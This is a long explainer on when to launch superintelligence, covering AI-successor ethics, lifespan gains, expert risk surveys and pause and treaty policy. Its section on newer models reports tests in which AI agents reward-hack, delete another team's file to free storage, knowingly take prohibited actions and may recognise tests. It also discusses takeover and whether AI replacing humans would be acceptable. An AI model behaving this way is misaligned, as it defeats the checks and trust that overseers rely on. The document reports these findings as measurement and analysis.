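- Consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. Many people think octopuses are conscious, although our last common ancestor with them was a primitive worm that lived over 500 million years ago. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by how a mind processes information, which would not rule out a computer.
- An AI's goals could seem pointless to us and still give it satisfaction. A person can get real pleasure from a luxury watch, and Barnett sees no reason why an AI couldn't get the same from making paperclips.
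- Developers train AIs largely on what people have written, so AIs will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable.
- Humans set a low standard. Few of us are utilitarians, and most of the conscious creatures we deliberately bring into existence are animals that we raise for food.

Barnett concludes that people who want a long delay are often protecting the human species for its own sake. He calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it because it favours one species over others. He compares AI replacing humans with the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, since in both cases everyone now alive dies and others carry on. He still thinks extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, and for their sake he supports research into making AIs share human preferences. But living people would also gain from an early launch, so he doesn't think their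 interests justify much delay.

How much his argument changes the delay worth accepting depends on the value of a future run by AIs compared with one run by humans. The next table gives our own calculation of the longest delay worth accepting to make a takeover one percentage point less likely, if humanity will probably survive anyway.

| Value of an AI-run future compared with a human one | If the future lasts a billion years | If there is a 20% risk every century |
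|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million years | 5 years |
| Half | 5 million years | 2.5 years |
| 90% | 1 million years | 6 months |
| 99.9% | 10,000 years | 2 days |
| The same | none | none |

If the future is long, haste would not be justified even if AI successors achieved 99.9% as much as we would have. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile unless they fell short by less than one part in a million. The decision therefore depends on whether AIs would do worse than humans on average, and very little on how much worse. If they would do even slightly better, the same reasoning would favour letting them take over.

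Barnett thinks it would be foolish to act on such a fine distinction. Someone who supports a pause because they are 51% confident that it would help could reverse their position after reading one good argument. Since we know so little about what AIs will value, he proposes concentrating on consequences we can estimate better, such as the effects on people alive today. This may be wise, but it gives up on the impersonal calculation without showing that the calculation favours speed.

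### Would AIs create as much value?

Several readers of Barnett's essay thought there was good evidence that AIs would do worse. One, who works on making AIs share human values, questioned whether they would feel anything. Pleasure and pain seem to help animals learn, but developers usually train an AI by adjusting it from outside, and the AI never receives the reward as something it could experience. Feelings may be how evolution solved the problem of fitting learning and thinking into a single brain, a problem AI developers don't have. The reader gave something like this perhaps a 20% chance of being true, and admitted that the number was made up.

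Barnett replied that doubt about whether AIs would be conscious is not enough to show that they would produce less value than humans. If they are 70% likely to be conscious, they need to produce only about 1.4 times as much value as humans when conscious to match them on average. They might easily do so, because they could be more numerous or have richer experiences for the same amount of energy. But nobody knows whether they would, so this reply is speculative too.

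Another objection is that any value at least some people hold now does better if humans stay in control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and living humans hold a thousand of them, including utilitarianism. An AI that served all human values equally would give utilitarianism a weight of one in a thousand, whereas an AI with values drawn at random from the whole million would give it an expected weight of one in a million.

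The details of this example are arbitrary, but the weight on utilitarianism could matter a lot. A different reader argued that computers built to support wonderful lives could produce far more wellbeing than similar computers doing ordinary work. Most future value might then come from the small share of resources that somebody devotes to creating it. This would make it less important whether ordinary AI workers enjoy their work, and more important whether anyone in charge wants to make the future good.

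Barnett answered that AIs who made themselves happy for selfish reasons would count as much as AIs created out of altruism. He also thinks the random draw misrepresents how AIs get their values, because wanting to create good experiences is a simple idea that many intelligent beings might arrive at, especially if they had learned from human writing. He added that human values are not stable either, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. The critics replied that our descendants will at least share our biology and much of our culture, so they will probably remain closer to us than AIs would.

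Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an "unaligned" AI. Barnett expects developers to put strong pressure on AIs to behave kindly, even if the AIs don't share our preferences exactly. One of his critics replied that this would amount to fairly successful alignment. If the critic is right, Barnett's hopes for AI successors depend partly on the safety work that a delay would allow.

Some people accept the charge of favouring humans. They say that they can judge a future only by human values, and that a world which neglected those values would be worse by that standard. Barnett asks whose values these are, since the values of one person, of everyone alive and of all future generations can differ greatly. People who defend favouring humans in this way may have a good reason for delay, but it is no longer the total utilitarian reason.

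A more cautious reply appeals to *option value*, the benefit of keeping a choice open. If humans stay in control, they can still hand the universe over if they later discover that AIs would make better use of it, whereas an AI takeover might be impossible to reverse even if the AIs turn out to feel nothing. Barnett responds that keeping the choice open is useful only if humanity would choose well, and he expects people to spend most of their resources on themselves. He also thinks waiting has consequences of its own, because the people alive today will die and a new generation will make the choice.

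His response weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. The option is worth something if humanity has even a modest chance of choosing well, and a delay of a few decades loses very little of a long future. Also, not every AI disaster would leave successors behind. A fairly simple system connected to nuclear weapons could kill billions without being able to build a civilisation of its own.

So Barnett's argument removes the impersonal case for delay only for someone who expects AIs to do at least as well as humans. For everyone else, it mainly changes the purpose of a delay. Even someone who would welcome AI successors should care whether those AIs can experience anything, whether their lives are pleasant or full of fear, and whether they can cooperate peacefully. All of this might depend on how developers build the first ones. Barnett grants that a short, well-used pause might bring some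 benefits, but he sees no guarantee that people would use the time to make AIs better instead of more obedient to human prejudices.

### Surviving and flourishing

A human future could also be worth much less than it might have been. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) points out that we can improve the future either by making near-term catastrophe less likely, which he calls *Surviving*, or by making the future better if we do avoid catastrophe, which he calls *Flourishing*. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) model the value of the future as roughly *Surviving* multiplied by *Flourishing*.

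To illustrate, MacAskill supposes that we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. These figures are close to his own views.

Present prospects: 0.8 × 10% = 8% of the best feasible future

Certain survival: 1 × 10% = 10%

Perfect flourishing: 0.8 × 100% = 80%

Making survival certain adds 2 percentage points to expected value, while making the surviving future as good as possible adds 72, or 36 times as much. Raising that future's value from 10% to 12.5% of the best possible would do as much good as removing all extinction risk.

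The result depends on the assumption that a future that would seem wonderful to us would still be far worse than the best possible one. MacAskill thinks this is likely. Most people imagine utopia as a society like ours without its worst problems, and he suspects that the gap between that utopia and the best futures is much larger than the gap between today and that utopia. If a surviving civilisation would instead achieve 80% of what is possible, the two kinds of work would have equal room for improvement.

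He adds that a world in which someone only just prevents extinction is probably badly coordinated or fragile, so its future is likely to be worse than average. People also have strong selfish reasons to prevent their own deaths and much weaker ones to improve the distant future, so he expects the world to neglect improving the future more than preventing extinction.

However, a larger problem isn't necessarily a better one to work on. We have some idea of how to make a pandemic less likely, but it is much harder to know what we could do today to make civilisation better in a million years. MacAskill considers this the best objection to his argument, and it is why he claims only that the two kinds of work have broadly similar priority, not that flourishing should come first.

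His argument doesn't support faster progress, because the break-even delay doesn't depend on how good each year of the future would be. A less valuable human future would be easier for AI successors to match, since they would have to achieve only 10% of what is possible, but they might still fall short.

The quality of the future affects the choice much more if the way we delay changes that quality. By the break-even formula, a delay that raised the quality of a billion-year future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth accepting even if it lasted 200 million years. But if enforcing the delay permanently lowered the quality from 10% to 9.9%, that loss would cancel out a rise in the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%.

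MacAskill thinks we know too little about the best futures to choose an ideal society now and steer towards it. He hopes instead for what he calls *viatopia*, a condition from which society can find its own way to the best ones. Existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions only after careful thought. His suggestions for getting closer to it include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving AIs good values of their own as well as a willingness to accept correction, and deciding carefully who may settle space and what rights digital minds should have. Several of these decisions may be hard to reverse once superintelligence is in full use, so on this view launching it could be premature even if it were certain to kill nobody.

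## What living people could gain, and what waiting would buy

Most of the delays so far were calculated by assuming that a successful launch would let people live for another 1,400 years, that the transition risk starts between 20% and 80%, and that a year of safety work removes a tenth of it. Some of these assumptions have much better evidence than others.

### How much longer could people live?

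Amodei makes the best-known case for large gains in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75, so he thinks another doubling, to 150, would roughly continue the trend.

But much of the first doubling of life expectancy came from preventing child deaths, a gain rich countries can't repeat. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied life expectancy in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Gains slowed from about 2.5 years a decade to about 1.5, and at the slower pace adding 70 years would take more than four centuries. They expect at most 15%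 of women and 5% of men to reach 100, unless medicine can slow ageing.

That exception is important because an adult's yearly chance of dying doubles roughly every eight years. A treatment that halved everyone's risk would make a 68-year-old as safe as a 60-year-old is now, which adds only about eight years of life. To add 70 years this way, medicine would have to cut death rates at every age by a factor of more than 400. Slowing the doubling works much better. If the risk doubled every 16 years from the age of 30, we calculate that half of today's 30-year-olds in rich countries would live past about 120.

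Olshansky and colleagues therefore have good evidence against Amodei's appeal to the trend, but not against his prediction, because they show what happens when medicine mostly treats one disease at a time. Amodei expects AI to find a better approach.

The number of years people would gain has little effect on how long to wait, provided it is large. In Bostrom's basic model with 10% safety progress a year, the acceptable risk is 19% if success gives people 1,400 more years and 17% if it gives them 400. It falls to 10% if they get 80 years, twice what they can expect now, and to 6% if they get 60.

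### What human trials have found

Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung-scarring disease, is one of the best tests of AI-designed medicine so far, because its maker, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule. In a Phase 2a trial, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 ml among those taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20 ml among those on the placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people and the margins of error overlap.

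Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. Only about 40% passed Phase 2, where researchers first find out whether a drug works, which is about average. The Phase 2 figure comes from just ten drugs, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules than at working out which part of a disease to target.

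Treatments for ageing itself are at an earlier stage. In the PEARL trial (2025), just over a hundred healthy older adults took either a placebo or a weekly dose of rapamycin, a drug that lengthens the lives of mice. After 48 weeks, rapamycin had made no difference to abdominal fat, the main outcome, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue and reported less pain. In January 2026, US regulators allowed Life Biosciences to begin a first human trial of partial reprogramming, which uses genes active in embryos to try to make old cells behave like young ones. It is a Phase 1 trial in people with damaged optic nerves, so even a complete success would provide little evidence about how long people can live.

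According to the industry group BIO, drugs that US regulators approved in the 2010s took about ten and a half years on average to go from their first human trial to approval, and only about 8% of the drugs that entered trials were ever approved. Amodei expects this to improve because powerful treatments are easier to test, and our own estimates, which use the standard formula for trials of this kind, support him. If 10,000 people in their sixties joined a trial and 1% of those on the placebo died each year, showing that a drug cuts deaths by a fifth would take about seven years, but showing that it halves them would take less than one. However, no trial of that length could establish that people will live for centuries.

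Worldwide access takes longer still. Doctors had effective combinations of HIV drugs by 1996, but only about a quarter of people with HIV were receiving treatment in 2010, and about three-quarters in 2023.

### Medicine without superintelligence

If ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, can keep people alive, fewer people will die during a delay. Suppose these advances halved the yearly death rate in Bostrom's basic model. With 10% safety progress, the acceptable risk would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best delay for a starting risk of 50% would grow from nine years to 15.

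A breakthrough against ageing could justify a much later launch, as in Bostrom's example of a fifty-year wait. He notes that the breakthrough might come from specialised uses of AGI, without deploying the whole system, and he thinks it is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he admits it would change his conclusions considerably.

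This complaint is reasonable, because the 1,400-year figure rests on treatments that don't exist. Someone who is confident that superintelligence would find them should give at least some weight to weaker AI finding a few first. Clinical trials would also delay a superintelligence's medicines, but this would barely change the best launch date, because the delay would make a launch worth less whenever it happened. If the treatments took ten years to reach everyone, the acceptable risk would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

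Bostrom points out that even if people no longer died, they might still want to launch eventually rather than wait forever, because life afterwards could be so much better.

### How large is the risk?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third of four surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The survey covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. Respondents to one question estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

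The fourth survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses, received replies from about 10% of the recipients, and analyzed 1,580 responses. It says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

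Other groups have answered related questions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the May and June 2026 results from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts asked.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
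| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
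| Audience at Harvard | Nearly the same as the AI researchers | 40–60% |

Most people in the last two rows took part because the subject interested them, so their answers are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. The results also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In an MIT study of 272 experts, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

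The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders have no consensus to trust. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the middle 90% of answers about extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even excluding answers of zero.

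Individual researchers have given higher figures, though they were not estimating the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

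### Why these numbers are weak evidence

Nobody has watched a civilisation build superintelligence, so estimates of the risk can't draw on a record of past cases as weather forecasts do. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure like 10% sounds scientific although no data support it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that the predictions are too vague to prove or disprove. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says nobody knows how to estimate the risk, though he considers 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

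These objections are right that estimates of the risk are imprecise, but they don't show that the risk is small. Being unable to estimate it would not justify treating it as zero.

Small differences in wording can also change the answers a lot. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. It isn't clear why the two answers are 56 years apart. LEAP's first report had a different wording problem. It presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that description. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

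Survey answers are also hard to use in the timing models. The models are based on the chance of catastrophe *if* superintelligence is launched at a given moment, whereas survey respondents estimate the chance that a catastrophe will happen at all. Someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence, must believe that the launch itself carries a risk of about 20%. One of Hanania's readers suspects that some of the optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates don't support going ahead without restrictions.

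For the same reason, the gap between LEAP's 2% and 10% doesn't measure what we would gain by waiting. The slow scenario describes AI that is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Forecasters agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but much of the gap may come from AI being less powerful in the slow scenario.

LEAP does give some indication of background existential risk. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and attribute about two-thirds of that to AI. That leaves roughly 5%, or about 0.07% a year, for everything else. Most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, so the existential risk should be smaller. This suggests the background risk of 1% a year in some of the earlier examples is too high, at least for dangers other than AI.

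Researchers disagree enough to change the answer on both ethical views. We calculated the best delay for each quartile of the December 2024 survey, treating the responses as transition risks and assuming 10% safety progress a year. The person-affecting figures use realistic death rates, and the impersonal ones assume a background existential risk of 0.1% a year.

| Starting risk | Person-affecting delay | Impersonal delay |
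|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | under a year |
| 10% | about 3 years | 22 years |
| 25% | about 10 years | 31 years |

### Do newer models behave better?

Every delay in that table depends on the guess that safety work removes 10% of the danger a year. The nearest thing to a measurement is how often AI systems misbehave in tests. In December 2026, Gray Swan, the security company that runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published results for 20 models on *reward hacking*, or satisfying whatever checks the work without properly doing the job. Each model attempted 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

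OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate for Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%, which is 87% lower than Flash's, but the two models may differ in size and purpose as well as age. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The results show that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, and that some have done much more about it than others.

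Developers have also reported progress. In August 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5 was substantially better than its earlier models at avoiding flattery and false statements and at resisting misuse. It said this when publishing its tests of Anthropic's models, part of an exchange in which each company tested the other's models. Such exchanges are more informative than a company's praise of its own product, but both companies warned that the tests were artificial and might not reflect ordinary use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

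The failures are difficult to count. The UK's AI Security Institute used one AI model to read the reasoning and actions of others and flag cheating. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor misses cases. The US standards agency NIST ran a similar analysis and says its numbers show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

### From better behaviour to lower risk

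Even if we counted every incident of AI cheating, we would not know how fast the risk of catastrophe is falling. If cheating drops from 5% of tasks to 1% while people give AI ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents doubles. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so a low rate still adds up. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would be more likely than not to cheat at least once in a hundred opportunities.

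According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that cheating could also do more damage as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, and that stronger models may find methods that are harder to detect. In those tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes noted that an action was prohibited and then took it anyway, so teaching a model the rules doesn't guarantee that it will follow them.

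The main problem is that the tests measure today's models, while the timing formulas require an estimate of the danger from a future superintelligence. Test results and the safety of a future superintelligence might improve together. But a model could also score well because it has learned to recognise tests, or because nobody has yet given it enough power for its remaining faults to matter.

Expert opinion doesn't show steady progress either. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 10%, despite another year of safety work. Researchers also came to expect advanced AI sooner, which may explain some of the rise, but the surveys can't separate that effect from the effect of safety work.

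Better safety research does not always make the world safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that selfish actors who want to survive should accept a riskier launch than humanity as a whole should. Sharing safety techniques with them could encourage them to launch when they would otherwise have waited.

### Real systems or decades of theory

Researchers also disagree about when safety work achieves the most. In his two-phase models, Bostrom assumes that safety work becomes much more productive once researchers have an actual AGI to study, because they could then raise its abilities gradually, look for failures at each level and build oversight into it.

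Recent experience gives this view some support. Developers could hardly have studied how AI agents cheat on office tasks before such agents existed. Society also learns from weaker versions of a technology. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview, Ord notes that people encountered less powerful cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. But he warns that if AI that improves itself makes five years of progress in one, the small failures that would have prompted better safety measures may never happen. One misaligned model could also corrupt all the more powerful systems that descend from it. So the surge in safety progress that Bostrom expects depends on capabilities staying fixed long enough for people to study them.

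Yudkowsky and Soares think people need to understand AI much better before building superintelligence. They argue that developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers can't inspect what a system is planning. They also argue that the goals developers train into an AI may not last once it can rewrite itself. A weaker system's good behaviour would then be little guide to how a stronger one would behave, and people might not get a chance to recover from the first serious mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but according to Bostrom they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the transition.

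If they are right, a constant rate of progress is the wrong model. The danger might barely fall for decades and then drop suddenly when someone understands the problem. Suppose the risk is 80% now and would stay there for 30 years, until a new theory cut it to 5%. At realistic death rates, about two-thirds of the people alive today would still be alive then. Averaged over everyone alive today, life expectancy would be about 900 years if humanity waits and 280 if it launches now. Waiting would be better for these people at any present risk above about 36%. We calculated these figures ourselves, assuming the theory arrives on time, which no one can guarantee. But they show that a long wait can benefit people alive today if it reduces the risk enough.

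The improvements so far in how AI systems behave are real, and they
came from working on actual systems. They don't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect such methods to work until AI becomes powerful enough to defeat them, so both sides predict much the same results from today's models.

### Which number matters most

Of the three quantities, we know the most about the gain in lifespan, though only partly. We know how many people die each year, and so roughly how many would die during a delay. How much superintelligence could extend lives is speculative, but above a few hundred extra years the exact figure barely affects the launch date. We know less about the size of the risk, on which informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 25 or more. We know least about the rate of safety progress, since researchers have no agreed way to measure it and can't say whether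 it is steady.

On the person-affecting view, the most important question is how much longer people alive today would live with superintelligence than with the medicine they could have without it. If they would live hardly any longer, they lose most of their reason to hurry, though they might still take some risk for better lives. If they would live centuries longer, whether they should wait months or decades depends on the starting risk and the rate of safety progress.

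On the impersonal view, the length of individual lives matters little. The rate of safety progress matters far more, and it also matters more than the background level of existential risk. When that level was low, changing only the rate of safety progress moved the best delay from eight years to 170.

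## Which policies would serve safety

Every delay calculated so far depends on somebody being able to choose the launch date. Bostrom compares this to having a knob that sets when superintelligence arrives, and says that in reality nobody fully controls the timing. Governments and companies can only adopt policies, and other people then respond to them. So giving safety absolute priority doesn't by itself settle whether to support a pause, a treaty, more safety research or faster growth.

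### Why the goal does not select a policy

If the aim is to minimise existential risk, a 5% chance of catastrophe is better than a 10% chance. To choose a policy, we also have to predict how it would affect the risk, and often it isn't clear whether a policy would raise or lower it.

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China could help or harm safety. They slow Chinese developers, which could give American companies a longer lead and more time for safety work. They could also convince China's government that talk of safety is an excuse for holding it back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI, and he also supported tighter chip controls, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper,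 described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has to judge which effect of the controls is larger, and can't work that out from a moral theory.

People who take the danger seriously disagree even about the effect of general AI progress. Some lean towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be safer. They expect the most dangerous period to begin when AI can do AI research by itself, and they think AI will improve more slowly during that period if computing power is still scarce when it begins. Others reply that faster progress now would only start the dangerous period sooner, before anyone knows how to get through it.

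A policy can also reduce one existential risk while increasing another. Suppose strict worldwide controls would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6%, but raise the chance of a permanent global tyranny from 1% to 6%. The combined risk would rise from 11% to 12%.

The best policy may not be achievable. The economic "theory of second best" holds that when the ideal is unavailable, the option that most resembles it isn't always the next best. Bostrom applies this to timing. A campaign for a well-designed five-year pause might produce a badly designed six-month pause, which could be worse than no pause.

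### A pause that may not hold

Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20% transition risk if companies launched it now, and governments are considering a five-year pause. If everyone observes the pause, safety work removes 10% of the danger a year and the risk falls to 12%. If they don't, the careful developers stop, less careful ones take over, and somebody launches almost at once with a 30% risk. (The numbers are ours, and we leave out background existential risk.)

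Five years matter very little on the impersonal view, so an impersonal thinker can simply compare the chances of catastrophe. If *c* is the probability that everyone complies, the pause is better when:

12% × *c* + 30% × (1 − *c*) < 20%, so *c* > 10/18 ≈ 56%

An impersonal thinker should therefore support the pause if compliance is more than 56% likely and oppose it otherwise. Two people who both give safety absolute priority could disagree about the pause because one trusts governments more.

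Someone who counts only people alive today must also consider that about 4% of them would die during the pause, at realistic death rates. Using the rest of Bostrom's basic model, we calculate that living people could expect 1,120 more years on average after an immediate launch, 1,186 if everyone observes the pause, and 980 if the pause fails. They should therefore prefer a pause to an immediate launch only if compliance is at least 68% likely.

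| Transition risk if the pause fails | Compliance needed on the impersonal view | Compliance needed on the person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 20% | 30% |
| 30% | 56% | 68% |
| 40% | 71% | 81% |

In each row, the two views differ only if the probability of compliance falls in a fairly narrow range. Outside that range, both lead to the same answer, and the dispute is about how companies and governments would behave.

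A longer pause separates the views much more. Twenty years of safety work would reduce the risk to about 2.4%, so an impersonal thinker would need only a 36% chance of compliance, though twenty years of compliance is much harder to achieve than five. Someone who counts only living people would gain nothing from the pause, even if everyone were certain to observe it. Death rates rise with age, so about a fifth of living people would die before the pause ended. We calculate that living people could expect about 1,110 more years on average with the pause, slightly fewer than the 1,120 from an immediate launch.

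In the example, compliance is all or nothing, but a real pause might collapse after three years or hold in every country except one. The result also depends on who is pausing.

### Three ways to pause

The simplest pause requires no government involvement. A company that reaches AGI before its competitors can use its lead to take extra precautions, then launch just before anyone catches up. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no enforcement and can't turn into a permanent ban. If the case for caution is clear enough, the next company might agree to pause too.

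But leads are short. Bostrom estimates the current one at a few months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, six months would cut a 20% risk only to 19%. At the much faster rates Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI arrives, six months would cut it to about 13%. This kind of pause is therefore worth much more if he is right that safety work speeds up sharply once researchers have a real AGI to study.

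A government moratorium could last longer and would bind every company in the country. But governments might exempt national security, which would push AI work into the military. Fewer outsiders could then see the work, safety efforts might be less competent, and it would be easier for someone to use AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a mass movement against AI than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. Governments could instead allow a system to launch once it meets safety standards. In theory this is better than a ban, but officials would have to write the standards precisely enough to apply them.

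An international ban could close the military loophole and stop developers from moving abroad. It also carries the greatest danger of becoming permanent, since development could not continue in any country. Bostrom suggests a more modest version for a close race, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

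### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In many of them, the pause fails. It might come too early, so that people conclude it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Countries might sign an agreement and cheat, or accuse each other of cheating until the dispute turned into a conflict. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while companies trained no new models, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended.

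Pause advocates reply that these are descriptions of a bad pause. A good one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would end only when there was broad agreement that going ahead was safe. This is true, but advocates can only campaign for a good pause, and they have to consider what they might get instead. A better reply is that carrying on as now is more dangerous than even a leaky pause. In the numerical example, this means the risk after a failed pause would be close to 20%, not 30%, so a fairly small chance of success would be enough to justify trying.

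Advocates also concede that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but they don't think one in 2026 would. Amodei agrees about the timing, although he doesn't want a complete halt. He says trying to align the 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

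Bostrom also lists dangers that would arise from a pause that works. People would be exposed for longer to risks that more advanced AI might have reduced. The economy might suffer, making people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over existing resources. A temporary pause might also become permanent, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

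A permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe. Someone who counts only living people has reason to worry about much shorter bans too, because on that view a century-long ban would be as bad as a permanent one.

Advocates answer that the economy grew well enough without advanced AI, and that more advanced AI may create more dangers than it removes. They also point out that governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without setting up a global tyranny. The comparison with nuclear material is encouraging, but it holds only while dangerous AI needs enormous data centres.

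The campaign could do harm even if no pause follows. If activists predict disaster and none comes, people may stop listening to them. Some activists might turn to violence, and AI companies might unite against the campaign and sideline their own safety researchers. But governments might also fund more safety research as a compromise. In the autumn of 2026, after Amodei's essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for slowing down, according to Alberto. This is some evidence against the fear that companies would unite in opposition, but it is hard to know how much the earlier campaigns contributed to their support, or whether the companies will act on it.

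### What a treaty would have to control

In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares set out what an international prohibition might contain. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require countries to report any run above 10²² to a new international agency. Countries would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into facilities that inspectors could visit. This rule would cover any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries outside the treaty would have no access to such hardware.

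Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose a similar agreement led by the United States and China. It would strictly limit training, to about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could keep using existing models.

Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. We calculate that a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring, running at half its maximum speed, would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five more years of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about six days.

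The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But monitoring researchers is more intrusive than counting chips. Banning the research prevents a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, but it also strengthens the control apparatus, which Bostrom also lists as a danger.

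Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair, so fear of tyranny doesn't automatically count against a treaty. Whether the treaty is safer depends on what limits its signatories put on the inspectors, and on whether anyone uses the extra time to work out how to govern superintelligence.

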